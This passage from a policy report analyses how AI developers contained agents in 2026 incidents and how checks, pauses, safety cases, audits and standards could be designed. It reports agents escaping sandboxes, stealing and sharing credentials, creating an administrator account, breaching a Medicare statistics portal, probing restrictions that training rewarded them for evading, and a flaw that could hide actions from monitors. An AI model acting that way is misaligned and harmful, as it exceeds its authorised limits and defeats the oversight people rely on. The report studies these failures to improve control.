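Agents are harder to contain when they share discoveries. In July, one agent found 14 working passwords for Hugging Face accounts and posted them where agents in later tests could use them. A calculation that treats each run as independent would underestimate the risk, because one success makes the next more likely. A containment test should include many agents at once and check whether they can leave messages for each other.

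### How quickly staff can stop a breach

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company introduced after the incident. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that the alert is a false alarm. If they cannot, they should pause the work.

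The first half hour starts when the monitoring system flags something, so it excludes any delay before the flag. A pass mark should measure time from the first forbidden action.

Even an hour can be too long to leave an agent running after an alert. On 11 July, agents shared working credentials for Hugging Face's systems 29 minutes after launching their attack on the company. On 19 July, almost five hours after the alert, an agent was still able to create a new administrator account inside OpenAI. To respond fast enough, a developer needs software that cuts an agent off automatically, and people can decide afterwards whether to restart it. False alarms would interrupt some legitimate work, but the developer can measure how much in drills. OpenAI is working on tools that end a test if staff do not respond to an alert.

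OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents had been reaching the internet for three days by then. But OpenAI designed the monitoring after studying what these agents did, so the estimate is not an independent test. New, unannounced drills would give better evidence.

Staff also need a complete list of the model's running copies. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack, but it found another version on 29 July.

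Outsiders can find gaps the developer has overlooked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

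OpenAI's safety monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its computing it monitors. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much agent activity goes unmonitored.

### Telling the people affected

A breach of an Australian government website took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States).

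| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency on 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email to the first time agency staff looked at it | About 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office hearing of the breach | 9 days |

OpenAI took 83 days to report the breach, or 84 counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. Its message described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Both sides contributed to the delay, since OpenAI could have telephoned a senior official and the government could have passed the message on faster. A pass mark should require confirmation from a named person, because sending an email does not prove that anyone has read it.

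OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. It discovered the breach only by reviewing billions of past training and test runs. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary committee that the company's response had not been good enough. He said new real-time monitoring had let OpenAI notify New South Wales of another case of unauthorised access within 48 hours.

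Anthropic had a similar delay. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the company's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest one in April. According to Infobae, the company's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that Anthropic had reviewed hundreds of millions of records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases involving Australian sites.

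Australia's government ordered a Rapid Review of the Medicare case and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November, but did not publish the findings behind them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" on misaligned behaviour and on cyber incidents involving agents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that companies decide for themselves whether to report such a breach. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to report.

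A deadline that started on discovery would have affected only the last 29 of the 83 days. For the first 54, nobody at OpenAI had noticed the breach. A reporting law therefore needs a second requirement, such as a maximum time between an agent's action and a review of its logs. Otherwise a company that rarely looks for breaches would have little to report.

Companies may also look less hard for problems if each discovery exposes them to punishment. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) says that the review recommended exploring "limited use" protections, which would restrict how regulators can use a company's incident reports against it. These protections could encourage companies to report near misses early. They could also shield a negligent company if they were too broad, so they should not cover evidence that a regulator obtains by other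 means. The government plans a regulator for frontier developers, but it has not yet defined a reportable incident or set a deadline.

### Safety cases

Containment checks produce separate pieces of evidence, and someone has to decide whether together they justify continuing. A safety case makes that reasoning explicit. The method comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to developing as well as deploying a model. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue.

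A safety case has a claim, an argument for the claim, and evidence for each step of the argument. It should also include what would defeat it. As an example, the table reconstructs a safety case that OpenAI could have made when it restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Agents in the hacking tests cannot reach the internet |
| Argument | They got out through the package store, and staff have closed that route |
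| Evidence | Staff removed the shared password, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted requests; three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July failed |
| What would defeat it | Another route out, through the store or any other service |

None of the evidence supports the argument's assumption that there was only one route. Even if the three attempts had been independent, three failures would be compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuild. A reviewer assigned to refute the case would probably have asked for a search for other routes before the restart.

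A more modest claim can be easier to support. Suppose the developer claims that staff will cut off any agent that gets out within an hour of its escape. The developer could show this with the results of 60 drills, a list of all running agents and proof that the shutdown works at night. The case would fail if agents could do serious damage in less than an hour, as they nearly did at Hugging Face, or if they could switch off the monitoring.

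OpenAI relies on monitoring to detect misbehaviour, alignment training to make it less likely, and security measures to limit its effects. A safety case that uses all three safeguards is stronger than one that depends on a single safeguard, but only if they do not fail together. On 19 July, agents obtained passwords, including some for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, so a security failure could also have disabled the monitoring. The developer should test for this by giving an agent administrator access in a drill and checking whether alerts still arrive.

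Safety cases for AI are much less mature than those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposed structure for arguing that control measures would hold even if a powerful model tried to defeat them, but note that nobody has demonstrated such a case. Developers also have an incentive to look for evidence that their controls would hold. Somebody who would not benefit from the training run should therefore get the time, access and computing power to try to refute the case.

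### What to do when a check fails

A failed check does not always require all work to stop. The right response depends on which systems share the fault and whether staff would notice any further trouble it caused.

| Decision | When it fits | Example from 2026 | What should end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed with limits | Staff know how far the fault extends, and monitoring still works | OpenAI restored a restricted way for models to run code soon after the Hugging Face incident | The full check passes |
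| Hold one activity | The fault affects one model, test or tool | OpenAI suspended internal access to a model for long-running tasks | New safeguards catch the past failures and fresh ones |
| Pause training | Several runs share the fault, or training reinforces the behaviour | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September | A fresh attempt to break containment fails |
| Withhold release | Staff can contain the model, but customers might not be able to | OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model passes on new tasks |

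If monitoring has failed, proceeding with limits is unsafe because staff cannot tell whether the limits are working. An unfinished check should count as failed for the activity it covers. Otherwise, a developer under time pressure would be better off leaving a difficult test unfinished than completing it and failing.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended its staff's limited access to a model that could work on a problem for a long time, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and staff judged everything the safeguards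 missed to be of low severity. This is a sensible first test, but OpenAI already knew about these failures, so the monitor should also be tested on new ones.

Pausing training can be necessary even if all the failures occurred in tests. OpenAI's incident report found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. Agents probed restrictions more often during one training run behind the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Fixing the sandbox and continuing the run might have produced a model that was better at escaping.

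Withholding release does little to contain a model inside the company. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra made more sense. According to Reuters, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, so releasing it would have put customers' systems at risk.

### The pauses of 2026

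Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each workload separately before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as it announced on 18 August. At that point, many projects involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety research first.

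OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. The run started on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the second pause ended on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its containment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI responded with repairs and tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes a new approach based on offline environments.

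OpenAI said in its statement that it had not found "a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while concealing their activity". This is a much weaker result than finding no route at all. There might still be an easy route that monitoring would detect, which may be acceptable if staff can cut agents off quickly. There might also be a difficult route that agents could use in secret, which would be a serious problem because capable agents have shown that they will persist for days. Before a restart, a new team of agents should attack the repaired system with at least as much effort as the first team did.

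Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

These pauses show that developers can stop valuable work when they consider the risk high enough. They are weaker evidence that developers restart at the right time, because each company judged its own repairs. The September escape suggests that OpenAI's August checks missed something, although the company contained the escape without another attack like the one on Hugging Face. If a developer published its restart conditions on the day a pause began, its decision to restart would be easier to assess.

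### Proposals to slow development

The 2026 pauses were responses to particular failures, but some people want developers to slow down before a failure so that checking can keep up. An early version of this idea came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists. Bodkin and colleagues quote the group's 2024 statement that no AI system should be able to improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance".

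In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, coordinate on the pace of progress, and support international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace development. Bodkin and colleagues note that Amodei's proposal includes capability checkpoints. For example, developers might agree that once a model can complete week-long research tasks without help, they will not train a stronger one until they have passed a set of containment drills.

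Checkpoints depend on good measurements. METR's tasks could not reliably measure the best models in mid-2026, so a checkpoint at a much longer time horizon would have been hard to apply. Choosing the right level is also a problem. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. But researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One thought that a more concrete line would be less closely related to the danger it was meant to prevent.

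Lifland and colleagues (2026) propose two other limits: a cap on the computing that developers use for research into making models more capable, and a mandatory delay before a new model may do AI research. The cap would limit how many experiments a company can run, and so how many someone has to check. But capabilities could keep growing if agents became better at choosing experiments, and a company might classify capability research as safety work to stay below the cap.

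The delay would give checkers time to test a model before it could affect its successor. In the earlier illustration, output doubles every four months and checking capacity every twelve, so after a year staff can check only 25% of the output. Suppose each doubling comes from a new model, developed mostly with the help of the previous one. A two-month delay would lengthen the cycle to six months, and by this rough estimate staff could check 2 / 2² = 50% of the output after a year.

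The share still falls, but more slowly. To keep it constant, the cycle would have to last twelve months, which means a delay of eight months. The delay would have less effect in practice because researchers would keep working with older models. They could also use the time to improve checking, which would help more.

Of these proposals, the delay fits the incidents of 2026 best, because it covers models before release. It would also need to cover hacking tests, since the attack on Hugging Face happened during one and did not involve AI research. Bodkin and colleagues object that none of the proposals requires the people responsible to understand the work before it continues. A team could therefore wait two months and learn nothing. Containment drills and comprehension audits would give developers specific tasks to complete during the delay.

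### Objections to slowing down

Competition is the most common reason for not slowing down. If American companies wait, Chinese ones may overtake them, and the world might then depend on models from developers that check less. A company that pauses alone may also lose customers and staff to rivals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found in 2025 that developers' policies set conditions for halting development if their safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt in such cases in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors.

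How much this matters depends on the length of the delay and the size of the lead. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, but came out eight months later. An 11-day pause would hardly affect that lead, but a two-month delay for each new model could use it up in four generations if Chinese developers did not slow down as well. Short pauses to repair containment are therefore much easier to defend than a permanent slowdown by one country, which is why Amodei's plan includes international cooperation. Poor containment also threatens the lead, because an intruder in a developer's systems might be able to copy its models.

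A slowdown would also postpone benefits, such as new medicines and better defences against hackers. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. During its containment tests, its agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by common web software. The Straits Times reports that corrected versions have since been released. Slower progress could leave such flaws open for longer. However, OpenAI found this one with existing models while its frontier training was paused. Delaying only the use of new models in AI research would allow other uses to continue, although it would still postpone the benefits of later models.

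Promises to slow down are hard to verify. Outsiders know about the 2026 pauses mainly because the companies announced them. A company could officially pause one run and move the chips to another, or describe the same work as an evaluation. Governments could use chip purchases and electricity consumption to check total computing use, but not what the chips are doing. Verifying a cap on capability research would require access to the company's internal job records. A delay in using a model for research is somewhat easier to check, because system logs can show when staff first gave it research tasks, provided the company cannot alter the logs.

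Finally, the leading companies might benefit from slowing everyone down. If all developers had to keep to the same pace, the current leaders would stay ahead, and small companies might be unable to afford secure research environments. An agreement among rivals to limit their progress could also break competition law. Legislators could reduce these problems by applying the rules only to developers above a certain level of capability or computing, and by having a public authority set the pace. A cap on computing would also restrict the largest companies most and reduce their lead, because smaller developers could keep growing until they reached it.

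## Writing standards that can be revised as models change

Pass marks and restart conditions are more useful when they are written into a standard that outsiders can also apply. But models and the methods for building them change every few months, so people need a quick way to revise the standard.

### The parts of a standard

A usable standard for checking AI development has seven parts:

1. Scope: the systems and kinds of work it covers.
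2. Trigger: the event after which someone has to do the check.
3. Evidence: the records the developer must keep and show.
4. Method: how to do the check, and who may do it.
5. Acceptable result: the pass mark, and what happens if the work misses it.
6. Stated uncertainty: how much confidence the result supports, and what remains untested.
7. Revision date: when the standard lapses unless someone renews it.

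*The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) has a similar list of five components: performance requirements, data disclosure, validation methods, protection against attacks, and acceptable levels of risk. Yoo would judge risk against real-world outcomes without the AI system rather than against zero risk. For a data filter, the fair comparison might be the filter engineers used to write by hand. His list has no trigger or revision date, and AI-designed models need both because the work changes so often.

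The sample standard below covers one kind of change, in which AI agents write or redesign a training-data filter. The standard and its limits are invented for illustration.

| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Scope | Any code that selects, removes or rewrites training data, if an AI system did large parts of the work (level 3 or above on Epoch AI's scale) |
| Trigger | Before the first training run that uses the code, and again after any change to the code or any new source of data |
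| Evidence | The engineer's request, the exact version of the code, every version the agents tried, the results of all earlier attempts at this test, and the name of the person who approved the work |
| Method | A tester who took no part in the work plants 10,600 reworded test questions, each based on a different original, and counts the survivors. An expert who did not write the request reads 300 removed pages chosen at random |
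| Acceptable result | At most 5 planted questions survive, and the expert would have kept at most 15 of the 300 pages. Otherwise nobody may train on the filtered data |
| Stated uncertainty | 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such questions survive, and 95% confidence that fewer than 8% of the removed pages were worth keeping. No claim about kinds of rewording that the tester did not plant |
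| Revision date | Six months after adoption, or at once if anyone finds a leaked question of a kind that the tester did not plant |

The test that allows five survivors gives the same confidence as a test of 3,000 planted questions that allows none, by the 3/*n* rule. The smaller test takes less than a third of the work, but it would reject many good filters.

| True survival rate of the filter | Chance of passing: 3,000 questions, no survivors allowed | Chance of passing: 10,600 questions, five survivors allowed |
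|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the limit) | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 56% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 47% | 95% |

With the smaller test, a filter four times better than the limit would still fail more than half the time, and engineers would soon regard the result as largely a matter of chance. The top row shows why the specimen requires developers to report all earlier attempts. A filter exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a nearly 40% chance of passing at least once if the developer can try ten times with new questions.

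### What existing standards check

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to a company's management processes. To certify a company, outside auditors confirm that it has an AI policy, assesses risks and impacts, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The company chooses which of its activities the certificate covers and sets its own objectives. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The standard has no pass mark for a data filter, so a company whose filter let through half the test questions could keep its certificate as long as it followed its procedure for finding and correcting such faults.

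AEF-1 covers the conditions under which outsiders evaluate a model. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum behind it as a network of independent evaluation organisations, so the evaluators wrote the standard for themselves. Evaluators use its checklist to show how they secured a minimum of independence, access and openness. They must disclose conflicts of interest, including any financial dependence on the developer, and their payment must not depend on the results. They also need the freedom to choose their own methods and measures, but meeting all these conditions does not ensure that their tests are good.

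An "audited" model may have been examined for two weeks through a chatbot or for years from inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that an auditor can state how much confidence an audit supports. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could conclude | What could still escape notice | Rough cost |
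|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of one model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that need skilled prompting; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some access to models' inner workings; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use; staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
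| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions; continuous monitoring | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company complied, even allowing for determined attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

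An AAL-1 auditor would probably never see the data filter. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat the test with planted questions if the filter was in the sample. Only an AAL-3 audit could establish that the company had not trained another large model on unfiltered data.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year, and the two higher levels in 2027 at the earliest, if investment began soon. METR's ten-day remote test of Claude Opus 5.5 was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit. Its 11-week study of Anthropic came closer to AAL-2 in length and access, but it measured the speed of research and did not audit the company's safety claims. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that could carry out such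 audits, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

US banks have had guidance on "model risk" since 2011. A model in this sense is a statistical method that turns data into estimates, for example of how many borrowers will default. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three banking agencies revised on 17 April 2026, describes checks on whether the model's design makes sense, whether its estimates match what later happens, and whether it still works as conditions change. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. AI companies could usefully adopt this idea by giving independent reviewers the power to stop a training run if, for example, they find that the filter leaks.

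However, the revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, adds that banks will face no criticism for not following the guidance, and that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that even the most mature discipline of model checking now leaves out the models that matter most here. The exclusion may still be better than applying rules that do not fit. A bank can compare a model's estimates of loan defaults with actual defaults, but often no single later outcome shows whether an agent did its research well.

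### Outcomes or processes, once or continuously

A standard can specify an outcome, such as fewer than one leaked question in 1,000, or a process, such as review by an engineer who did not write the filter. Yoo quotes advice from Australia's Productivity Commission to regulate outcomes where possible, because rules about a specific technology can quickly become outdated. The limit on leaked questions would make sense whether a person or any number of agents wrote the filter, but a rule that an engineer must read every line of the filter might become impossible to follow within a year.

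But an outcome limit only works if someone can measure the outcome. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) notes that an attacker can corrupt training data in ways that nobody can detect in the finished model. It compares this to medicines and nuclear power, where inspectors have to oversee the whole process because nobody can tell from the final product whether it is safe. A standard writer can therefore set outcome limits where a good test exists and process rules for everything the test depends on, such as honest records and an independent tester, as the specimen does.

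The writer also has to decide how often to check. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking faster-changing things more often. An auditor might examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use software to monitor settings and behaviour continuously.

The filter needs the full test only when the code or the data sources change. Between full tests, web pages may start to contain leaked questions in a new form. If the filter had started to let through 1% of planted questions, a small automatic test with 300 fresh ones each month would have a 95% chance of showing at least one getting through. It would usually miss a rise to 1 in 1,000, so it can't replace the full test.

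### Public or secret tests, and Taylor's proposal

The writer of a standard has to decide how much of a test to publish, because secret questions are less likely to leak but harder for outsiders to check. In August 2026, Taylor argued for more public testing because the hacking tests under Executive Order 14409 are classified, so a hospital that buys an AI system cannot find out which tests it passed. He wants NIST's AI centre to publish a second tier of tests alongside the classified ones. This tier would start with biodefence, child safety and ways of tracing AI-generated material, because a NIST consortium that began with more than 200 organisations already works on these subjects.

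In his plan, government-funded engineers would work alongside the developers' teams and measure models during development. If an engineer ran the planted-question test on the day agents changed a filter, the engineer could have a faulty filter repaired that afternoon, before any model trained on the data.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a different body, funded by AI companies, that would test models the companies volunteered up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this places the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Taylor's own engineers would have the same problem to a lesser degree, since they would depend every day on the developer's staff for access and explanations. Public funding and publishing their results would reduce that dependence.

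Critics say that public tests show an adversary what to evade. Taylor replies that cryptographers settled this question decades ago, since the algorithms that protect federal systems are public and people trust them partly because they are public. The comparison supports publishing the test methods but not the questions, because an encryption algorithm can be public when its users keep the key secret, and test questions are more like the key.

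A testing body can therefore publish the method, the scoring program and some examples, but keep the current questions secret until it has replaced them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST will evaluate models on blind datasets. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators report their methods, the exact configuration they tested and the uncertainty in their results, but withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. In biodefence, even old questions may have to stay secret, because the answers could help someone make a weapon.

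Taylor has a business interest in the outcome. He runs Axiomatic AI, which develops AI for engineering with formally verified reasoning, and he wants formal reasoning checks built into the public tests. Much of his case rests on his experience setting up the government's testing centre and does not depend on his company's technology. But federal agencies should be careful not to favour formal proof over other evidence when they buy AI systems, since most claims about a model's behaviour can't be formally proved.

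### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and a significant change to a device normally requires another review. This is a poor fit for software that improves with new data. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA's guidance of December 2024 for AI-enabled devices divides the plan into three parts:

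1. a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks;
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

For example, the manufacturer of a program that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require each new version to find at least 95% of the strokes in a fresh set of scans. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release any version that meets this requirement without submitting another application. The manufacturer would have to apply again to add tumour detection, because the plan does not cover it.

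An auditor or regulator could treat the data filter in the same way. It would approve the test with planted questions once, and the developer could then change the filter every week without waiting for new approval, as long as each version passed the test.

Advance approval works less well for changes nobody has foreseen. The FDA expects a plan to list specific changes that keep the device within its intended use, but a general-purpose model has no narrow intended use, and research agents may develop training methods that no plan describes. The FDA has also normally reviewed the original device, while no US regulator has to approve a frontier model before a company uses it. Advance approval therefore suits routine parts such as filters and test software, but a new training method would still need its own review.

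### Lessons from FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. A manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to test its module against the standard. The laboratory sends its report to a validation programme that NIST runs with Canada's cyber security centre, and the reviewers there issue a certificate if they are satisfied. US agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information have to buy validated modules. Taylor credits this rule with creating a market for trustworthy modules, and he wants agencies to use their purchases of AI in the same way.

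The programme has run since 1995, but by 2024 manufacturers often waited more than a year for the government's review after the laboratory had finished its tests. NIST has acknowledged that the process often takes too long for the industry's product cycles and has been working to automate parts of it. It also began issuing interim certificates that expire sooner to reduce the queue. At the recent pace, about six new records would be set on Epoch AI's capabilities index while an AI model waited a year for its certificate.

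Each certificate covers a particular version of a module, so if a manufacturer fixes a security flaw, agencies may have to choose between a certified version with the flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. AI developers change their models much more often, so they would face this choice all the time.

AI standards could copy the use of accredited laboratories and government purchasing, but not the requirement that a small office approve every version. If the office approved the test procedure in advance, the developer could submit results for each version automatically, and the office could repeat a random sample of the tests.

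### Keeping a standard up to date

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim and colleagues argue that writing fixed standards for auditing AI is harmful because the standards multiply, contradict each other and soon go out of date. A standard can become inadequate even if the model stays the same. In early 2023, for instance, programmers released AutoGPT, which let existing language models pursue multi-step plans, a use that developers' audits had not foreseen. The paper therefore proposes a permanent board that keeps revising both the standards and the audit methods, as similar bodies do in accounting and aviation.

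These comparisons are the main argument for a board, but they do not show that it would be fast enough. The European standards committees also had a continuing mandate, yet they missed their deadline. An AI standards board would probably need full-time staff, fixed deadlines and permission to change technical details without everyone's agreement.

Putting the technical details in an annex makes such changes easier. The second version of FIPS 140 stayed in place from 2001 until NIST approved a successor in 2019, but NIST kept the list of acceptable encryption methods in an annex and updated it many times in between. In the specimen, the main text would set the limit of 1 in 1,000, and an annex would list the kinds of rewording to plant. If someone found that translated questions were getting through, the board's staff could add them to the annex within days.

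AI testing shows signs of a similar division. NIST's *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation* describes a general framework without prescribing specific methods, because methods are changing so quickly. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) recommends an appendix with separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models. But NIST does not expect to maintain the document after handing it to the international standards process. If nobody else is responsible for updating the appendix, it will become outdated as quickly as any other text.

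Automatic triggers help when nobody is paying attention. Brundage and colleagues want every certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lose its status if one of them changes significantly. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change has to be. A board could also set a trigger for the tests themselves, such as a promise to replace any test within 60 days once a model scores above 90%. The hardest tier of FrontierMath lasted only 14 months, so a standard that relied on it and was reviewed every two years would have had no useful test for the last ten months.

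An expiry date forces people to reconsider the whole standard. ISO normally reviews its standards at least every five years. At the recent pace, five years would include about 32 record-setting dates, compared with three in the specimen's six months. If the requirement simply lapses when the board misses the expiry date, developers gain by delaying the renewal. Replacing it with a stricter rule, such as human review of every change to a filter, would give them a reason to help the board finish on time.

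Frequent revision makes it hard to compare results from different versions of a test. A falling failure rate could mean better filters or easier questions. At each changeover, the tester can run both the old and new versions of the test on the same filter to measure the difference.

### Whether anyone can write good standards yet

Dean Ball's objection in Hyperdimensional goes beyond the difficulty of keeping up with AI. In February 2026, he doubted that officials could yet design good standards, including tests for AI systems engineered by other AI systems. He argues that more advanced AI will change what a standard can achieve, and that better understanding of the technology will change what people want from one. He expects technologists, not officials, to work out good practice.

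Ball would instead have private auditors verify that developers follow their own safety plans, much as financial auditors verify company accounts. He puts the average cost of a financial audit at under 0.1% of a public company's revenue, though he got that figure from an AI tool and checked it only against some web searches.

His doubt is most convincing for rules that prescribe particular safeguards and less convincing for rules about evidence. With almost any future method of building a filter, a tester would still have something to plant questions in, and keeping a record of failed attempts will remain a good idea as models improve. The comparison with accounting also has a weakness, because financial auditors rely on detailed accounting principles that a private body had to write under government supervision.

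Auditing developers only against their own plans would also reward vagueness. A company that promises "appropriate" filtering can hardly fail an audit, which gives it an advantage over one that promises fewer than 1 leaked question in 1,000. Brundage and colleagues, including Ball, would have auditors consider industry best practice and any applicable regulations as well as the company's own policies.

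Another danger is box-ticking, in which a company meets the wording of a standard but misses its purpose. Marks (2026), a compliance consultant, warns against this in an article on TEVV-Athlon, a NIST draft that deliberately contains no standard list of tests. He points out that a company can complete a process without understanding the evaluation, and cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim for it. In the specimen, agents might learn which rewordings the tester's software usually produces and build a filter that catches only those, though fresh secret questions make this harder.

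Making the standard more flexible only partly solves the problem. Brundage and colleagues observe that rigid standards encourage box-ticking, but loose ones let companies seek out a lenient auditor. A board can instead test the standard itself. A year after adoption, it could search the training data behind a sample of filters for leaks of every kind. If the filters that easily passed the test leak as much as those that barely passed, the test is not measuring anything useful and the board should replace it.

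Standards can also favour large companies. A $1 million audit at AAL-2 would cost 0.01% of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $10 million. Large companies can also afford to send more experts to standards committees, which may then choose limits that suit those companies' tools. Free public tests of the kind Taylor proposes would lower the cost for smaller developers. Legislators could also exempt small developers. However, a small company can now build on a powerful model released by someone else, so the exemption should depend on what the model can do rather than on the company's revenue.

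## Assigning responsibility for the checks

Even a good standard for data filters achieves little if no organisation has to apply it. Four responsibilities need to be assigned: doing the check, setting the criteria for passing, checking the checker, and answering for any harm. Different parties can hold them. For example, an engineer could test the filter, a standards body could set the pass mark, a regulator could repeat some of the tests, and a court could decide who compensates the victim of a fault that everyone missed.

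### Who could take on each responsibility

| | Doing the check | Setting the criteria | Checking the checker | Answering for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the code, logs and staff at hand, but wants the work to pass | Knows what can go wrong, but may choose easy limits | Can test its AI checkers, but can't vouch for itself | Controls the risk and can usually pay, but holds the evidence against it |
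| Outside auditor | Has less to gain from a pass, but depends on the developer for access | Sees several companies' methods, but profits from rules that require audits | Can re-examine a sample, but also needs checking | Would take more care if liable, but could rarely pay for a disaster |
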